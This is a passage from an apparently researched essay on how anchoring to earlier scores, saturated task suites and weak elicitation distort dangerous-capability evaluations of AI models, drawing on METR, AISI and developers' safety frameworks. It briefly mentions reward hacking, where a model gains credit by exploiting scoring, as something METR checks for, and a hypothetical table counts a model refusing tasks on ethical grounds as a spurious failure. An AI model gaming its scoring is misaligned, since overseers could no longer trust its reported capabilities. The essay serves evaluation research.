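where p(t) is the chance of success on a task that takes a human t hours, h is the 50% time horizon and b sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. When t equals h, the chance is one half.

Suppose the longest tasks in a suite take 16 hours and b is 1. A model that succeeds on half of its attempts at those tasks has a horizon of 16 hours. With eight successes in ten attempts, the estimate rises to 64 hours, and with nine it rises to 144. With ten, those attempts set no upper limit on the estimate. One extra success can more than double the estimate because the suite has no harder tasks on which to measure where the model starts to fail.

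Repeating the same few tasks doesn't solve this problem, because the result still depends heavily on which long tasks the suite contains. METR gives the example of GPT-5, which had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. On tasks that took people between 90 minutes and three hours, it succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest.

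AISI's cyber suite had only six tasks of eight hours or more. AISI reports that Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt, even with a limit of 2.5 million tokens. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and solved the sixth every time once AISI removed the limit. In May, AISI said that without the limit, success rates were too high for it to calculate time horizons. The suite had become too easy, and the limit kept it usable by making models fail tasks they could otherwise do. The resulting time horizons therefore partly measure how efficiently a model uses tokens.

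METR reached a similar limit. In its progress report for February 2026, METR (2026) noted that most of the tasks behind its original time horizons took people eight hours or less. That month, METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, with a confidence interval of 5 to 66 hours. Lee (2026) explains in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* that the model had solved some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which made it difficult to put an upper limit on its ability. On 8 May, METR added Claude Mythos Preview to its chart and warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its current tasks.

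### How a noisy result makes the old trend more influential

When a new score is very uncertain, it makes sense to rely more on earlier ones. In the weighting formula above, raising the new test's typical error from 3 points to 12 raises the weight on the prediction from 0.2 to 0.8. A test that has become too easy can therefore make old results more influential without anyone making a mistake. But a prediction from old scores is least useful when progress has just sped up, and a test with too few hard tasks may not detect the change.

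*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) describes a forecast that Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, made in January 2026 for the longest time horizon at the end of the year. The latest measurement was about five hours, for Claude Opus 4.5, and horizons had been doubling a little less than twice a year, which implied somewhat under 20 hours by December. Cotra set her central forecast higher, at 24 hours, because progress might have sped up. She gave a 20% chance of a result below about 15 hours and a 20% chance of one above about 40.

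Less than two months later, METR estimated Opus 4.6's time horizon at about 12 hours, and Cotra wrote that her forecasts felt much too conservative. At the long-run pace, a five-hour horizon would have grown to only about six and a half hours in the two and a half months between the two models. METR's central estimate was almost twice that, but the measurement could not rule out the old trend because its interval, which Cotra gives as 5.3 to 66 hours, still included six and a half hours.

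Cotra updated her view but did not take the 12 hours literally. She noted that the suite was nearly saturated and had few very long tasks, and that the human times for those tasks were more often guesses. Someone more attached to the old trend could have used the same uncertainty as a reason not to update. Lee concluded that nobody could tell whether the apparent acceleration was real or a statistical artefact.

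### METR's longer tasks

METR published new measurements on 20 November 2026. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presents its tests of public models on abilities that could speed up AI research. METR added tasks that would take people far longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones, according to *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (Newsroom America, 2026), which summarizes reporting by MIT Technology Review.

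On tasks with a checkable answer, the best models now seem to be well beyond the 16 hours at which METR had considered its measurements unreliable. *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) cites The Information's account that recent models, including GPT-6 Astra, can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, or roughly 40 hours. The difference doesn't show how much the old tasks understated capabilities, because Astra is also newer than the models on METR's May chart. Separating the effect of the tasks from that of the newer model would require results for the same models on both sets of tasks.

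The new tasks changed the estimated rate of progress less than they changed the estimates for individual models. Faisal gives a doubling time of roughly 3.6 months, compared with about four months before the update. The old suite's ceiling therefore seems to have been a bigger problem for measuring individual models than for estimating the long-term trend, although both figures come from news reports.

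Models showed weaknesses on the open-ended tasks. METR asked them to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the evaluations useful, according to Newsroom America. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. They had still improved at designing evaluations, from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier to "borderline above the bar" for newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5. An evaluator who kept the older suite would have missed both how much models had improved on long, checkable tasks and how much they still struggled with judgement.

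There is good evidence that AISI's and METR's task sets became too easy, but much less evidence that they stayed in use because evaluators wanted to preserve the old scale. METR enlarged its suite twice in 2026, in January and in November. Building longer tasks is also expensive, since METR normally pays skilled professionals to complete each one to measure how long it takes. Timing one person on a 40-hour task takes a full work week. Cost could explain the delay in adding longer tasks even if nobody cared about keeping the old scale.

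### Stopping when the score looks right

An earlier score could also affect how hard a team works on the next test. Suppose a team's previous model scored 40% and each new generation has usually added about 8 points, so the team expects 48% from the next model. It runs the test, looks for problems and tries again, as in this invented series.

| Round | Change to the test | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | First run | 35% |
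| 2 | Repair a bug that cut off instructions | 44% |
| 3 | Write a clearer prompt | 49% |
| 4 | Add a debugger | 61% |
| 5 | Raise the token budget | 68% |
| 6 | Revise the prompt again | 69% |
| 7 | Try another scaffold | 69% |

A team that stops when the result matches its expectation will finish after the third round and report 49%. A team that continues until two rounds in a row each add no more than one point will report 69%. The second team runs four more rounds of elicitation and reports a score 20 points higher, although both teams tested the same model and neither misread a result.

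The first team stopped because its result was close to the prediction. With this stopping rule, any model whose score rises past 48% will end up with a result near 48%, whether it could have reached 50% or 90%. The match may make the team feel confident, but it shows only that the model can reach at least 49%.

If the first team had expected 75%, it would have scored higher, because it would have kept looking for faults until it reached the plateau at 69%. On Jacowitz and Kahneman's anchoring index, the effect is (69 − 49)/(75 − 48), or about 0.74. That is twice the effect of the wheel of fortune, and it comes entirely from how long the team keeps working.

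The error can also carry over to the next model. With a baseline of 49% and a usual gain of 8 points, the team will expect the new model to score 57%. If that model could reach 80% with full elicitation, a team that stopped near 57% would underestimate it by about 23 points, and the recorded scores would still show steady and predictable progress.

Waiting for a plateau is safer, but "plateau" needs a careful definition. The gain in the invented series fell from 9 points in the second round to 5 in the third, so a team that stopped as soon as progress slowed would also have reported 49%. The next change happened to give the model a tool it needed, and the score rose by 12 points.

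It is unknown how far this describes real teams, but METR's account of its procedure shows where an expectation could influence an evaluation. Its staff first try the model on a small development set, where they choose a scaffold and fix spurious failures. They then run the model six times on each task in a larger test set, about 1,000 runs in total. The whole process usually takes at least one or two weeks. The account gives no rule for when to stop work on the development set, so that decision presumably depends on judgement and available time.

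Other parts of the procedure limit the influence of expectations. Because the development and test sets are separate, staff can't keep adjusting the scaffold until the final score looks right. After the main runs, METR checks whether the model had enough tokens, since too few can make the score too low. It also looks for reward hacking, where a model gets credit by exploiting the scoring instead of doing the task, which can make the score too high. METR presents these as routine steps and doesn't say whether an unexpected score leads to more checking than an expected one.

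Selective checking would fit the record of measurements of physical constants, where new values tended to stay close to earlier ones. It would also fit the Project Naptime and Palisade cases, since both teams chose benchmarks whose published scores looked too low. Outsiders have little reason to repeat a test when its score looks plausible.

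## When do developers, researchers and forecasters rely on results from older models?

Evaluators often skip testing a new model, or test it only briefly, because an earlier model's result seems close enough, and so they miss a chance to correct the old score. Developers may rely on earlier results when they release a small update. Researchers' results go out of date before their papers are published, and forecasters depend on the scores available when they make their predictions.

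### When a developer assesses a new model separately

Under its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), a voluntary framework for managing catastrophic risks, Anthropic publishes a Risk Report every three to six months. Each report covers all its publicly deployed models and any internal ones that pose significantly greater risks than those it has already reported on. Between reports, Anthropic promises a separate risk analysis of a new public model only if it judges the model "significantly more capable" than every model whose risks it has already analysed in public. In each report, it expects to analyse similar models together and justify each grouping.

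A developer can also use a particular older model to decide which new models need a risk report. In February 2026, Anthropic (2026) wrote that it was becoming harder to rule out that its models had crossed a threshold for automating AI research, and that the assessments were more subjective than it would like. It had therefore promised a report on the risk of sabotage for every future frontier model that clearly exceeded Claude Opus 4.5. It published one for Opus 4.6, but the promise wouldn't require one for a later model only slightly better than Opus 4.5.

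OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) applies to any new or updated deployment with a "plausible chance" of reaching a capability threshold whose risks existing safeguards don't address. This includes every frontier model OpenAI plans to release, and major changes to an existing model, such as letting users fine-tune it. The framework also covers incremental updates and distilled models (smaller models trained to imitate larger ones) if they show "unexpectedly significant increases in capability". An internal committee, the Safety Advisory Group, decides unclear cases.

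OpenAI presumably bases its expectations on how the earlier model performed, so whether an increase counts as unexpected depends on those older results. Anthropic's rule has a similar difficulty, because someone has to measure a model's ability before deciding whether it is significantly more capable. A quick test with an old token budget might miss most of the new model's gain. The developer could then decide that a full evaluation was unnecessary and never discover that the quick test was too weak.

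Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) is also built around capability levels that could bring severe risks. Google DeepMind (2025) describes early-warning evaluations, followed by broader assessments that end with an explicit decision on whether the risk is acceptable. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary on the latest version, calls it an improvement but criticises it for still relying on internal judgement with limited external accountability.

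### Why developers reuse earlier results

The best argument for reusing results is that testing less often can give developers time to test more carefully. Anthropic's first policy required evaluations every three months. In October 2024, Anthropic reported that it had finished its latest round three days late because its teams were refining their elicitation, and that the delay had improved the results. It extended the interval to six months to avoid rushed work, saying the shorter interval had forced teams to put frequent evaluations ahead of more comprehensive testing and better methods.

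Many updates also give little reason to expect new dangers. For example, quantising a model means storing its weights less precisely so that it runs more cheaply. This rarely makes a model more capable, so a month of expert testing would probably repeat the old result. OpenAI says that if a model is below its High threshold, versions it distils, fine-tunes or quantises from that model will ordinarily need no additional safety measures, unless there is reason to believe their capabilities have increased significantly.

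OpenAI also divides its testing into two kinds because it now releases models more often. It runs automated tests, which it calls scalable evaluations, on every covered model. Each test has an "indicative threshold", a preset score suggesting that the model may have reached a dangerous level of capability. Slower "deep dives", which can include expert red-teaming or laboratory studies, check whether the automated results are correct. If a model stays below the indicative thresholds, the Safety Advisory Group may conclude that no further action is needed.

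So an older model can affect the verdict even when the developer has tested the new one. In a hypothetical example, a deep dive finds that a model scoring 60% on an automated biology test gives novices little help in a laboratory, so the developer sets the indicative threshold at 70%. The next model scores 65% but is much better at diagnosing failed experiments, which the test barely covers. The 65% score is accurate, but the developer based the 70% threshold on what such scores meant for the older model.

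### How small updates and better methods add up

Several small updates can add up to a large change even if no single update looks important. Suppose a developer fully evaluates a model that scores 40% on a hacking test, then releases five updates that each add 4 points. If the developer repeats the full evaluation only after a gain of 10 points over the previous release, none of the five updates will trigger one, even though the last scores 60%. If it instead compares each update with the last model it fully evaluated, the third update will trigger a new evaluation.

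Anthropic's rule falls between these two. Anthropic compares a new model with every model whose risks it has publicly analysed, including in a system card (a document published with a model's release). The point of comparison can therefore move up with each release, even if the analysis was fairly brief. The regular Risk Reports limit how long this can continue, since each must cover every publicly deployed model.

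Elicitation can improve even when the model doesn't change. Anthropic's 2024 policy accounted for this by requiring a comprehensive assessment after either a fourfold increase in effective compute or six months of accumulated improvements made after the main training. Effective compute combines the amount of training computation with the efficiency of the methods. The current policy has neither trigger. It requires Risk Reports to include evaluation results for each model, but doesn't specify whether Anthropic must retest older models with newer methods.

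OpenAI explicitly treats any single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model might do in real use. It says it monitors new elicitation techniques and reassesses its evaluations "as needed", but it sets no schedule for doing so. According to its *Frontier Governance Framework*, OpenAI does decide every six months whether to update the Model Reports, which record its risk assessments, for its most capable models. It will not consider an update necessary if the model's capabilities haven't materially changed, if OpenAI plans to release a more capable model within a month, or if the model counts as "similarly safe or safer" under the EU's code of practice.

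The code requires developers to minimise under-elicitation, but it also contains a provision that OpenAI uses as a reason to leave an earlier assessment in place. The two are compatible if the earlier assessment was thorough. If it missed much of the first model's ability, that model looked safer than it was, and a second model might look similarly safe only by comparison. The exemption therefore depends on how well the earlier assessment, which nobody has repeated, elicited the first model's abilities.

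GPT-6 Astra shows how quickly a developer's assessment can change with further testing. OpenAI first thought the model might reach its Critical level for cybersecurity, at which a model can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected systems without step-by-step human guidance. After gathering more evidence and running more evaluations, it concluded that Astra did meet the threshold, according to OpenAI's *Path to Astra*. In 2025, OpenAI had written that it expected to update its framework before any of its models reached that level. On 18 August 2026, two weeks before it announced its conclusion about Astra, OpenAI was still rewriting the framework, according to *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026).

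### Do company reports support their conclusions?

Reusing an earlier result is risky if the evaluation that produced it was flawed. Critics of the reports companies published in 2025 complained that the elicitation was often weak and that companies didn't explain why their results showed a model was safe.

Anthropic's results on part of RE-Bench, a set of AI research tasks, are an example of weak elicitation. Anthropic measured a score of 0.24 for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 0.21 for its predecessor, often called Sonnet 3.6. METR had already obtained 0.51 from Sonnet 3.6. The 0.03 improvement between models was a tenth of the difference between the two organisations' scores for Sonnet 3.6. Anthropic's scores might still have been a fair guide to which model was better, but both were probably far below what the models could achieve.

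Google DeepMind at first reported a score of about 0.15 on its only test of AI research ability, with one attempt per task. It later recalculated the score to allow several attempts and got about 0.72. Someone who can recognise the best of several answers will get closer to 0.72. Anyone who compared the original 0.15 with the next model's score over several attempts would have mistaken the change in scoring for rapid progress.

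The second complaint is that the companies don't adequately justify the conclusions they draw from scores. OpenAI's o3 matched or outperformed human experts on three of four biology tests, and the company described the fourth as close to saturation. OpenAI still concluded that the model was below its High threshold, without saying what result would have changed this conclusion. Anthropic repeatedly pointed out that Claude Sonnet 4 was less capable than Claude Opus 4, which it thought might have dangerous biological capabilities. But a less capable model can still be above the threshold, so the comparison doesn't show that Sonnet 4 was safe.

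Anthropic had acknowledged a related problem in October 2024, when it said that some of its evaluations had lacked basic techniques, such as step-by-step reasoning or choosing the best of several answers. It considered the risk of substantial under-elicitation low and said it was now systematically tracking such gaps. It gave no figures for how much the missing techniques would have raised scores.

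There was reason to check. Anthropic's policy at the time called for a sixfold scaling buffer between its current models and a dangerous threshold. Davidson and colleagues had estimated that step-by-step reasoning improved performance on many tests as much as a more than ninefold increase in training computation. If Anthropic's models had benefited as much, leaving it out could have hidden a gain larger than the buffer. The estimate came from older models and different tests, so it doesn't show that Anthropic's conclusion was wrong.

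The written policies also leave companies a lot of discretion. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored 12 companies' frameworks on 65 criteria adapted from fields such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. It found that phrases such as "may consider" and "as appropriate" make it hard to predict what a company will do or to tell whether it has kept a commitment.

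Those scores measure what companies promise in writing, and a company's practice may be better or worse. They also predate the 2026 versions of Anthropic's and Google DeepMind's frameworks. But the rules for when to retest a model are similarly vague, since terms such as "significantly", "materially" and "unexpectedly" leave the decision to the company.

### Research papers that test older models

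A research paper can mislead readers about current AI even if its tests of the chosen model were perfect, because developers may have released several better models between the experiment and publication. In *Frontier Lag* (2026), Gringras and Salahshoor measured how far behind such papers are. Their search for papers on language models published between January 2022 and April 2026 returned 112,303 candidates, of which 18,574 evaluated a language model. These papers covered medicine, law, coding, education and scientific reasoning.

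To compare the models, they used the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines results from many benchmarks on a scale where GPT-5 scores 150. For each paper, they calculated

gap = ECI of the best public model at the time of testing − ECI of the model tested

For the 12,668 papers with enough information, the median gap to the frontier was 10.45 points. That is about 1.3 times the 7.9-point difference between Claude 3.7 Sonnet (142.0) and Claude Opus 4.5 (149.9). The gap to the frontier also grew by about 4 points a year, which suggests that the models in papers were improving more slowly than the best ones available.

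The headline figure depends heavily on when the tests took place. Only 18.4% of the papers with full text available gave the date of their evaluation, so Gringras and Salahshoor estimated it for the rest. Among the 746 papers that gave a date and tested a model with an ECI score, the median gap was 3.52 points. Researchers who report dates may be more careful about using recent models, or the estimated dates may have been too late, which would make the best available model look further ahead than it was. There is good evidence that researchers tend to test models that lag behind the best available, but the typical gap could be a third of the headline figure.

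Some researchers also test a cheaper model when a stronger one from the same family is available, such as GPT-4o mini instead of GPT-4o. Many leave out the settings readers need to interpret a score. Among papers on reasoning models, only 21.2% of full texts and 2.2% of abstracts reported whether reasoning was switched on. Reasoning settings and scaffolds can change a score by tens of points, as they did for GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3.

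Gringras and Salahshoor illustrate how such shortfalls could combine by multiplying the fraction of performance that remains after each one. If nine separate choices each preserve 90% of a model's performance, the result is

0.9⁹ ≈ 0.39

or 39% of what the model could have achieved. Using fractions drawn from published comparisons, they get an overall figure of about 12%. That figure is only an illustration, because several of the comparisons also changed the model, and the calculation assumes that the effects are independent. A different scaffold often changes a score very little, so multiplying the largest published effects would exaggerate the usual loss.

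Readers can make the problem worse by treating a result for one model as a result for AI in general. The audit estimates that 52.5% of abstracts worded their conclusions as claims about "AI" or a similarly broad category. In the audit's hypothetical example, a clinical study tests GPT-4o mini without reasoning, tools or web search and concludes that "LLMs fail at clinical diagnosis". A news headline then turns this into a claim about AI, and doctors and policymakers repeat it long after better models are available.

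Gringras and Salahshoor didn't repeat any of the experiments with newer models, so their findings don't show that the papers' results were wrong. They also don't know why researchers chose the models they did. The reason could have been publication delays, cost or limited access rather than anchoring on old scores. They propose a 13-item checklist for reporting the model, its version and its settings, which would let readers see how old a result is.

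### Forecasts based on old results

A forecaster who relies on outdated papers will start from too low an estimate of current ability. If progress is steady and the forecaster knows the correct rate, the resulting delay is simple to calculate:

delay = gap in the starting estimate / annual progress

If the best models improve by 10 ECI points a year, a forecaster who starts 10.45 points too low will predict a milestone about a year too late, and one who starts 3.52 points too low will predict it about four months too late.

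An outdated rate of progress can cause a larger error than an outdated starting score. If a milestone is 20 points away and models improve by 10 points a year, they will reach it in two years. A forecaster who knows the current score but uses an older rate of 5 points a year will expect it to take four. This error grows with the distance to the milestone, whereas an outdated starting score makes the forecast late by the same amount for every milestone.

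Both errors may have causes other than anchoring. The first forecaster may never have seen the newer results, and the second may have had good reason to expect the old rate to continue. Anchoring would also lead forecasters to predict dates that are too late, because people who start from an old score may adjust too little, as the students in Tversky and Kahneman's experiments did.

Good forecasters will also predict some dates that turn out to be too late. When a forecaster gives a median date, the milestone should arrive earlier about half the time. With ten independent milestones, at least eight would arrive before their median dates about 5% of the time by chance. AI milestones aren't independent, because one unexpected advance can bring many of them forward, so ten late forecasts may provide little more evidence than one.

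Cotra's forecast of METR's longest time horizon for the end of 2026 shows how hard it is to interpret a single miss. News reports in November described 40-hour tasks, which are much longer than her central estimate. But she had given a 20% chance of a result above roughly that length, and a calibrated forecaster would miss this way about one time in five. She may still have adjusted too little, but METR's new tasks could explain part of the difference.

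Some predictions have erred in the other direction. Anthropic's first policy called for stronger safeguards once a model could replicate and adapt autonomously. According to the policy's change log, Anthropic decided a year later that this ability, at the level it had originally considered, would not require those safeguards. The company had overestimated how dangerous the ability would be, which is a different mistake from misjudging when it would arrive.

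Forecasters who anchor on old, low scores are likely to predict capabilities too late, but those who anchor on a recent burst of progress could predict them too early. If AISI's 14-hour cyber time horizon kept doubling every 50 days, it would reach about 2,200 hours in a year, more than one person's full working year. A forecaster who extended that trend would greatly overestimate capabilities if progress slowed.

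One of Anthropic's thresholds compares current progress with past progress. Anthropic considers AI research dramatically accelerated if, among other conditions, capabilities improve at double both the expected rate and the fastest sustained rate seen before AI contributed much to the research. If tests underestimate the newest models more than they underestimated older ones, Anthropic could miss such an acceleration. If it improves its elicitation without retesting the older models, it could mistake the resulting higher scores for an acceleration.

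## How does a team bring out what a model can do?

A written procedure can keep evaluators from using an earlier score to decide when their work on a test is finished. Under METR's elicitation guidelines of March 2024, they base that decision on why the model failed rather than on whether the total looks right. They prepare the model, run it on practice tasks, examine its failures, fix what they can and repeat. They then run it on a separate set of tasks and report that result. In AXRP's podcast interview *AI Evaluations with Beth Barnes* (2024), Barnes, of METR, said that a benchmark is usually just a data set, whereas METR had in mind a protocol for using one.

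It would take evaluators too long to try everything a determined user might eventually try, so the guidelines also let them judge which remaining failures a little more work would fix and correct the score for those.

### Preparing the model

METR starts with a model that has at least basic fine-tuning for following instructions, using tools and pursuing a goal over many steps. The scaffold should be the best available, and must at least let the model reason step by step, run commands and see their output, and work on tasks too long to fit in its context (the text it can take in at once). If the model or scaffold has several versions, evaluators should use the one that performs best, or explain why they expect it to be among the versions they ran.

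A team can use older models' performance as a minimum for a new one. According to METR, a new model shouldn't be noticeably worse than the previous generation at basics such as following instructions or using its tools in the right format. Using earlier results as a minimum is safer than using them as a target score, because the team does more elicitation when the model falls short. Meeting the minimum doesn't show that the elicitation was good enough.

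A team also needs a rule for setting the token budget. In its example protocol, METR (2024) set the budget for each task to at least twice what a human's labour on that task would cost. If an expert charges $100 an hour, the model gets at least $200 worth of tokens for a one-hour task and $1,600 for an eight-hour one. Because the budget grows with the task, it doesn't cut off the longest tasks first, as a fixed limit does. METR justified stopping at twice the human cost partly by observing that the agents of early 2024 generally didn't make good use of much more computation. But AISI has since found that newer models do benefit from very large budgets in cybersecurity, so a team that adopts the rule today should test whether its own model benefits from a larger budget.

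### Spurious failures, real failures and tradeoffs

When the model fails on a practice task, evaluators look for the cause and put the failure in one of METR's three classes.

| Class | Meaning | Example | Rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spurious | An easy fix exists that would work on nearly any task | The model describes how to do the task instead of doing it | Fix it on the practice tasks and on the final test |
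| Real | No obvious fix exists | The model struggles to use information from earlier in a long task | Try to fix it on the practice tasks, but let remaining failures on the final test stand |
| Tradeoff | A fix exists for this task but may cause failures on others | The model's summary of its work omits something important, but longer summaries could fill its context | Either treat it as spurious, or try to fix it on the practice tasks and let remaining failures stand |

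Failures caused by bugs are always spurious, whether the bug is in the scaffold, the task or the computers running the test. Failures caused by a model's bad habits are harder to classify. METR suggests that if one is spurious, an attentive person without special expertise should be able to spot and correct it, and the same mistake should recur, mostly in the same direction. For example, a little training could change a model's habit of always underestimating how hard tasks are, but a model that misjudges how many tokens an approach will take, sometimes guessing too high and sometimes too low, has a real limitation.

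A failure caused by missing knowledge can be spurious or real. If the model fails because it doesn't know today's date, the failure is spurious, since adding the date to the prompt would help on every task. If the model needs a hint that applies only to one task, the failure is real.

Evaluators repeat the cycle of running, reading and repairing until no spurious failures remain on the practice tasks and they have addressed every major type of failure, or at least the five most important if new types keep appearing. Then they run the final test, read every run that fell short of the best score and write down why it did. In their report, they state that they know of no easy way to improve the model's performance dramatically.

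### Twenty failed runs

In a hypothetical example, a model makes 40 attempts on the final test and fails 20, for a score of 50%. The evaluators sort the failures, fix the causes where METR's rules allow it, and rerun those attempts.

| Cause | Failed runs | Class | Successes after repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scaffold cut off the instructions | 4 | Spurious | 2 |
| Model refused on ethical grounds | 3 | Spurious | 1 |
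| Model submitted an unchecked answer with budget left | 3 | Spurious | 1 |
| Model checked every step and ran out of tokens | 2 | Tradeoff | 1 |
| Browser failed to display an unusual web page | 2 | Tradeoff | 1 |
| Model misunderstood a technical concept | 6 | Real | Not rerun |

If the evaluators repair only the ten spurious failures, four more attempts succeed and the score rises to 24 out of 40, or 60%. If they repair the tradeoffs too, it rises to 65%. METR also lets evaluators save labour by counting a spurious failure as a success without rerunning it. Counting all ten this way would give 75%, and counting the tradeoffs as successes too would give 85%.

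The rules therefore allow any of these four scores for the same model on the same test. Evaluators should report which option they chose, and they should choose it before they see the results. Otherwise, a team expecting about 60% could pick the option that gives 60%.

Reruns can also raise a score by luck. If a model succeeds half the time on every task, rerunning ten failures without changing anything will turn about five of them into successes. Rerunning every attempt after a repair, including the successes, avoids this problem but takes more compute.

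### How METR has used the method

METR published the guidelines as informed guesses, before it had carried out a full evaluation with them. It later tried the classification on OpenAI's GPT-4o, which it had run ten times on each of 77 tasks in a simple scaffold. Trained annotators identified the most important mistake in each of 152 failed runs. METR classified 78 of these mistakes (51%) as spurious, 68 (45%) as real and 6 (4%) as tradeoffs. The most common types were bad reasoning (43 cases), flawed plans (25) and premature answers (18). The five most common types accounted for 74% of the failures, so METR's rule of addressing the top five would have dealt with most of them.

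METR then tested whether repairing one type of mistake would lead to success. It picked ten failed runs in which the model had jumped to a conclusion its earlier reasoning didn't support. Staff rewound each run to that point, had the model generate new actions until one avoided the mistake, and let it continue, repeating the repair whenever the model made that type of mistake again. Four of the ten runs then succeeded.

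The experiment is too small to give a reliable success rate, and some of the runs might have succeeded on a second try without the repair. Still, it suggests that counting every spurious failure as a success would give too high a score. The repair also may not have brought out everything the model could do. Half of the remaining failures happened because the model kept repeating much the same action until it ran out of tokens, and METR's guidelines list repetitive behaviour among the spurious failures.

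The method doesn't always lead to a firm conclusion. METR found that OpenAI's o1-preview and o1-mini didn't exceed the best public model it had already evaluated, but said it could not confidently put an upper limit on their abilities. A team that relied more on the earlier model's score might have reported the finding without the caveat.

In its current time-horizon evaluations, METR still uses separate practice tasks to fix spurious failures. During the test runs, its staff often restart runs because the infrastructure breaks or a task needs fixing. METR's public description of the process doesn't include classifying every failed test run or counting any as successes. The current scores are therefore simpler to interpret than the adjusted ones in the 2024 guidelines, but a recurring model error that first appears on the test set may lower them.

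*Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) reports that METR has replaced Vivaria, the software it built in 2023, with Inspect, AISI's open-source framework. Sharing a framework makes it easier for teams to repeat each other's tests, but a fault in it could affect many teams at once.

### Why practice tasks and test tasks must be different

The practice tasks are called the development set, and the tasks for the final score are called the test set. If a team used the same tasks for both, it would pick up improvements that work only on those tasks and some that are due to chance.

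Suppose a team tries 20 prompts on the same 40 tasks, and the model's true success rate with every prompt is 50%. Each measured score has a typical error of about 8 points. If the errors are independent, the best of the 20 scores will be about 65% on average. On 40 new tasks, the prompt with the best score would average about 50%.

A prompt or scaffold can also overfit, meaning that it fits the development tasks too closely. METR treats a development score far above the test score as a warning sign, especially if the model also fails in different ways on the two sets. Overfitting can make the final score too low, as in this invented case.

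| Agent | Development set | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| Before tuning | 40% | 39% |
| Lightly tuned | 58% | 52% |
| Heavily tuned | 70% | 45% |

Heavy tuning gave the agent tricks that help on the development tasks but hurt its performance on others. A team that ran only the heavily tuned agent on the test set would report 45% for a model that can reach at least 52%. METR therefore recommends that teams who suspect overfitting also try a less heavily tuned agent. But choosing between agents by their test scores turns the test set into another development set, so a team that does this repeatedly needs new tasks for its final score.

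In July 2026, AISI and similar bodies in other countries published joint guidance on such splits in the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science's *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models*. They describe tuning on the same data that produces the final result as one of the most common and serious mistakes in elicitation. They recommend three separate sets: two to five items to explore by hand, 70–80% of the items for tuning, and 20–30% for the final evaluation. The guidance mainly covers automatically graded questions, but much of it also applies to agents.

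Reserving most items for tuning makes the final score less precise. A benchmark with 100 questions would leave about 25 for the final evaluation, and a score of 50% on those would have a margin of error of about 20 percentage points in either direction. The Network calls its percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items usually matters more. METR instead uses a small development set and a larger test set. This makes the final score more precise, but the small development set may miss some kinds of failure.

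### Telling a gain from noise

Elicitation involves dozens of small experiments, and many apparent gains are due to chance. AISI published its structured protocol in 2025 to make this work more consistent across its teams. Its researchers may vary the prompt, the tools or the scaffold, have the model write several answers and choose the best, or let several copies of the model criticise each other's work. Before they start, AISI expects them to measure a baseline, decide how they will analyse the results and run a pilot study.

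The comparison makes sense only if the grading stays the same. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science says evaluators should always use the same scoring criteria and graders, but may vary prompts and other settings between models if the aim is to find out what each model can do. This partly helps teams that keep old settings to make scores comparable, since they can keep the old grading and still give the new model a prompt that suits it.

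In a hypothetical comparison, a team tests a model once with an old prompt and once with a new one on the same 40 tasks. The model solves 18 tasks with the old prompt and 22 with the new one, an apparent gain of 10 percentage points. The results differ on 12 tasks, of which the model solves eight only with the new prompt and four only with the old one. If the prompts were equally good, each of those 12 tasks would be equally likely to favor either prompt, and a split at least as uneven as eight to four would happen about 39% of the time. If the new prompt kept winning and losing at the same rates, the team would need about 230 tasks for an 80% chance of a statistically significant result.

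Running each task several times also reduces the noise. METR saw large differences between identical runs even at temperature zero, which is supposed to make a model's output predictable by having it always choose the most likely next token.

AISI's researchers report failed ideas as well as successful ones, which saves colleagues from repeating them. This also helps readers judge how likely it is that the best result was luck, since a gain is weaker evidence if it was the best of 30 attempts than if it was the only one. The Network similarly recommends recording every change, the reason for it and its effect. However, AISI describes elicitation as "part science, part craft", and expects its norms for the more intuitive parts to change with experience.

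### When to stop

A team can use a plateau rule, such as stopping after two changes in a row that each add no more than one point, to avoid stopping just because it has reached the score it expected. The rule protects against this only if the team adopts it before testing begins. The Network considers it best practice to also have colleagues review the planned experiments and a draft of the report before the team gets access to the model.

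Noise makes plateaus hard to recognise. If the measured difference between two rounds has a typical error of 4 points, a change that really adds 5 points will appear to add 1 or less about 16% of the time. A change that does nothing will appear to add more than 1 point about 40% of the time, and the team will carry on for no reason. A one-point rule makes sense only if the team can measure differences of about a point, which it usually can't do on a small development set.

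A more basic weakness is that a plateau shows only that the methods the team tried have stopped helping. A team could reword a prompt until the score stopped rising and never learn that the model needed a debugger. In Project Naptime, GPT-4 Turbo gained far more from better tools than from 20 attempts with the original prompt. So a plateau rule should require the team to try different kinds of change, such as a larger budget, another scaffold and fine-tuning, before counting the score as flat.

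Even then, the rule can't exclude a method nobody thought of. Redwood Research calls the effectiveness of elicitation "a messy empirical question". METR considers it "moderately good evidence" if a developer's team can't achieve much greater capabilities in a month, since other people would then probably need a large effort to do so. But it acknowledges the team might have missed a simple trick, and that progress in building agents could later make the same gains much easier. UK AISI lists such progress among its reasons to test a system again. METR only asks evaluators to declare that they know of no strategy that would predictably bring a large improvement, not to rule out that one of a hundred untested strategies would work.

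Repeating a test reduces random error but doesn't correct for weak elicitation. In METR's example protocol, a developer that wants to show with 95% confidence that a model is below a danger threshold repeats the whole set of tasks until the confidence interval lies below the threshold, or else treats the model as above it. The developer has to correct for checking the result several times, because each check is another chance to get a score that is low by chance. But even after many runs, a scaffold that cuts off every instruction could produce a score of zero with a very narrow interval.

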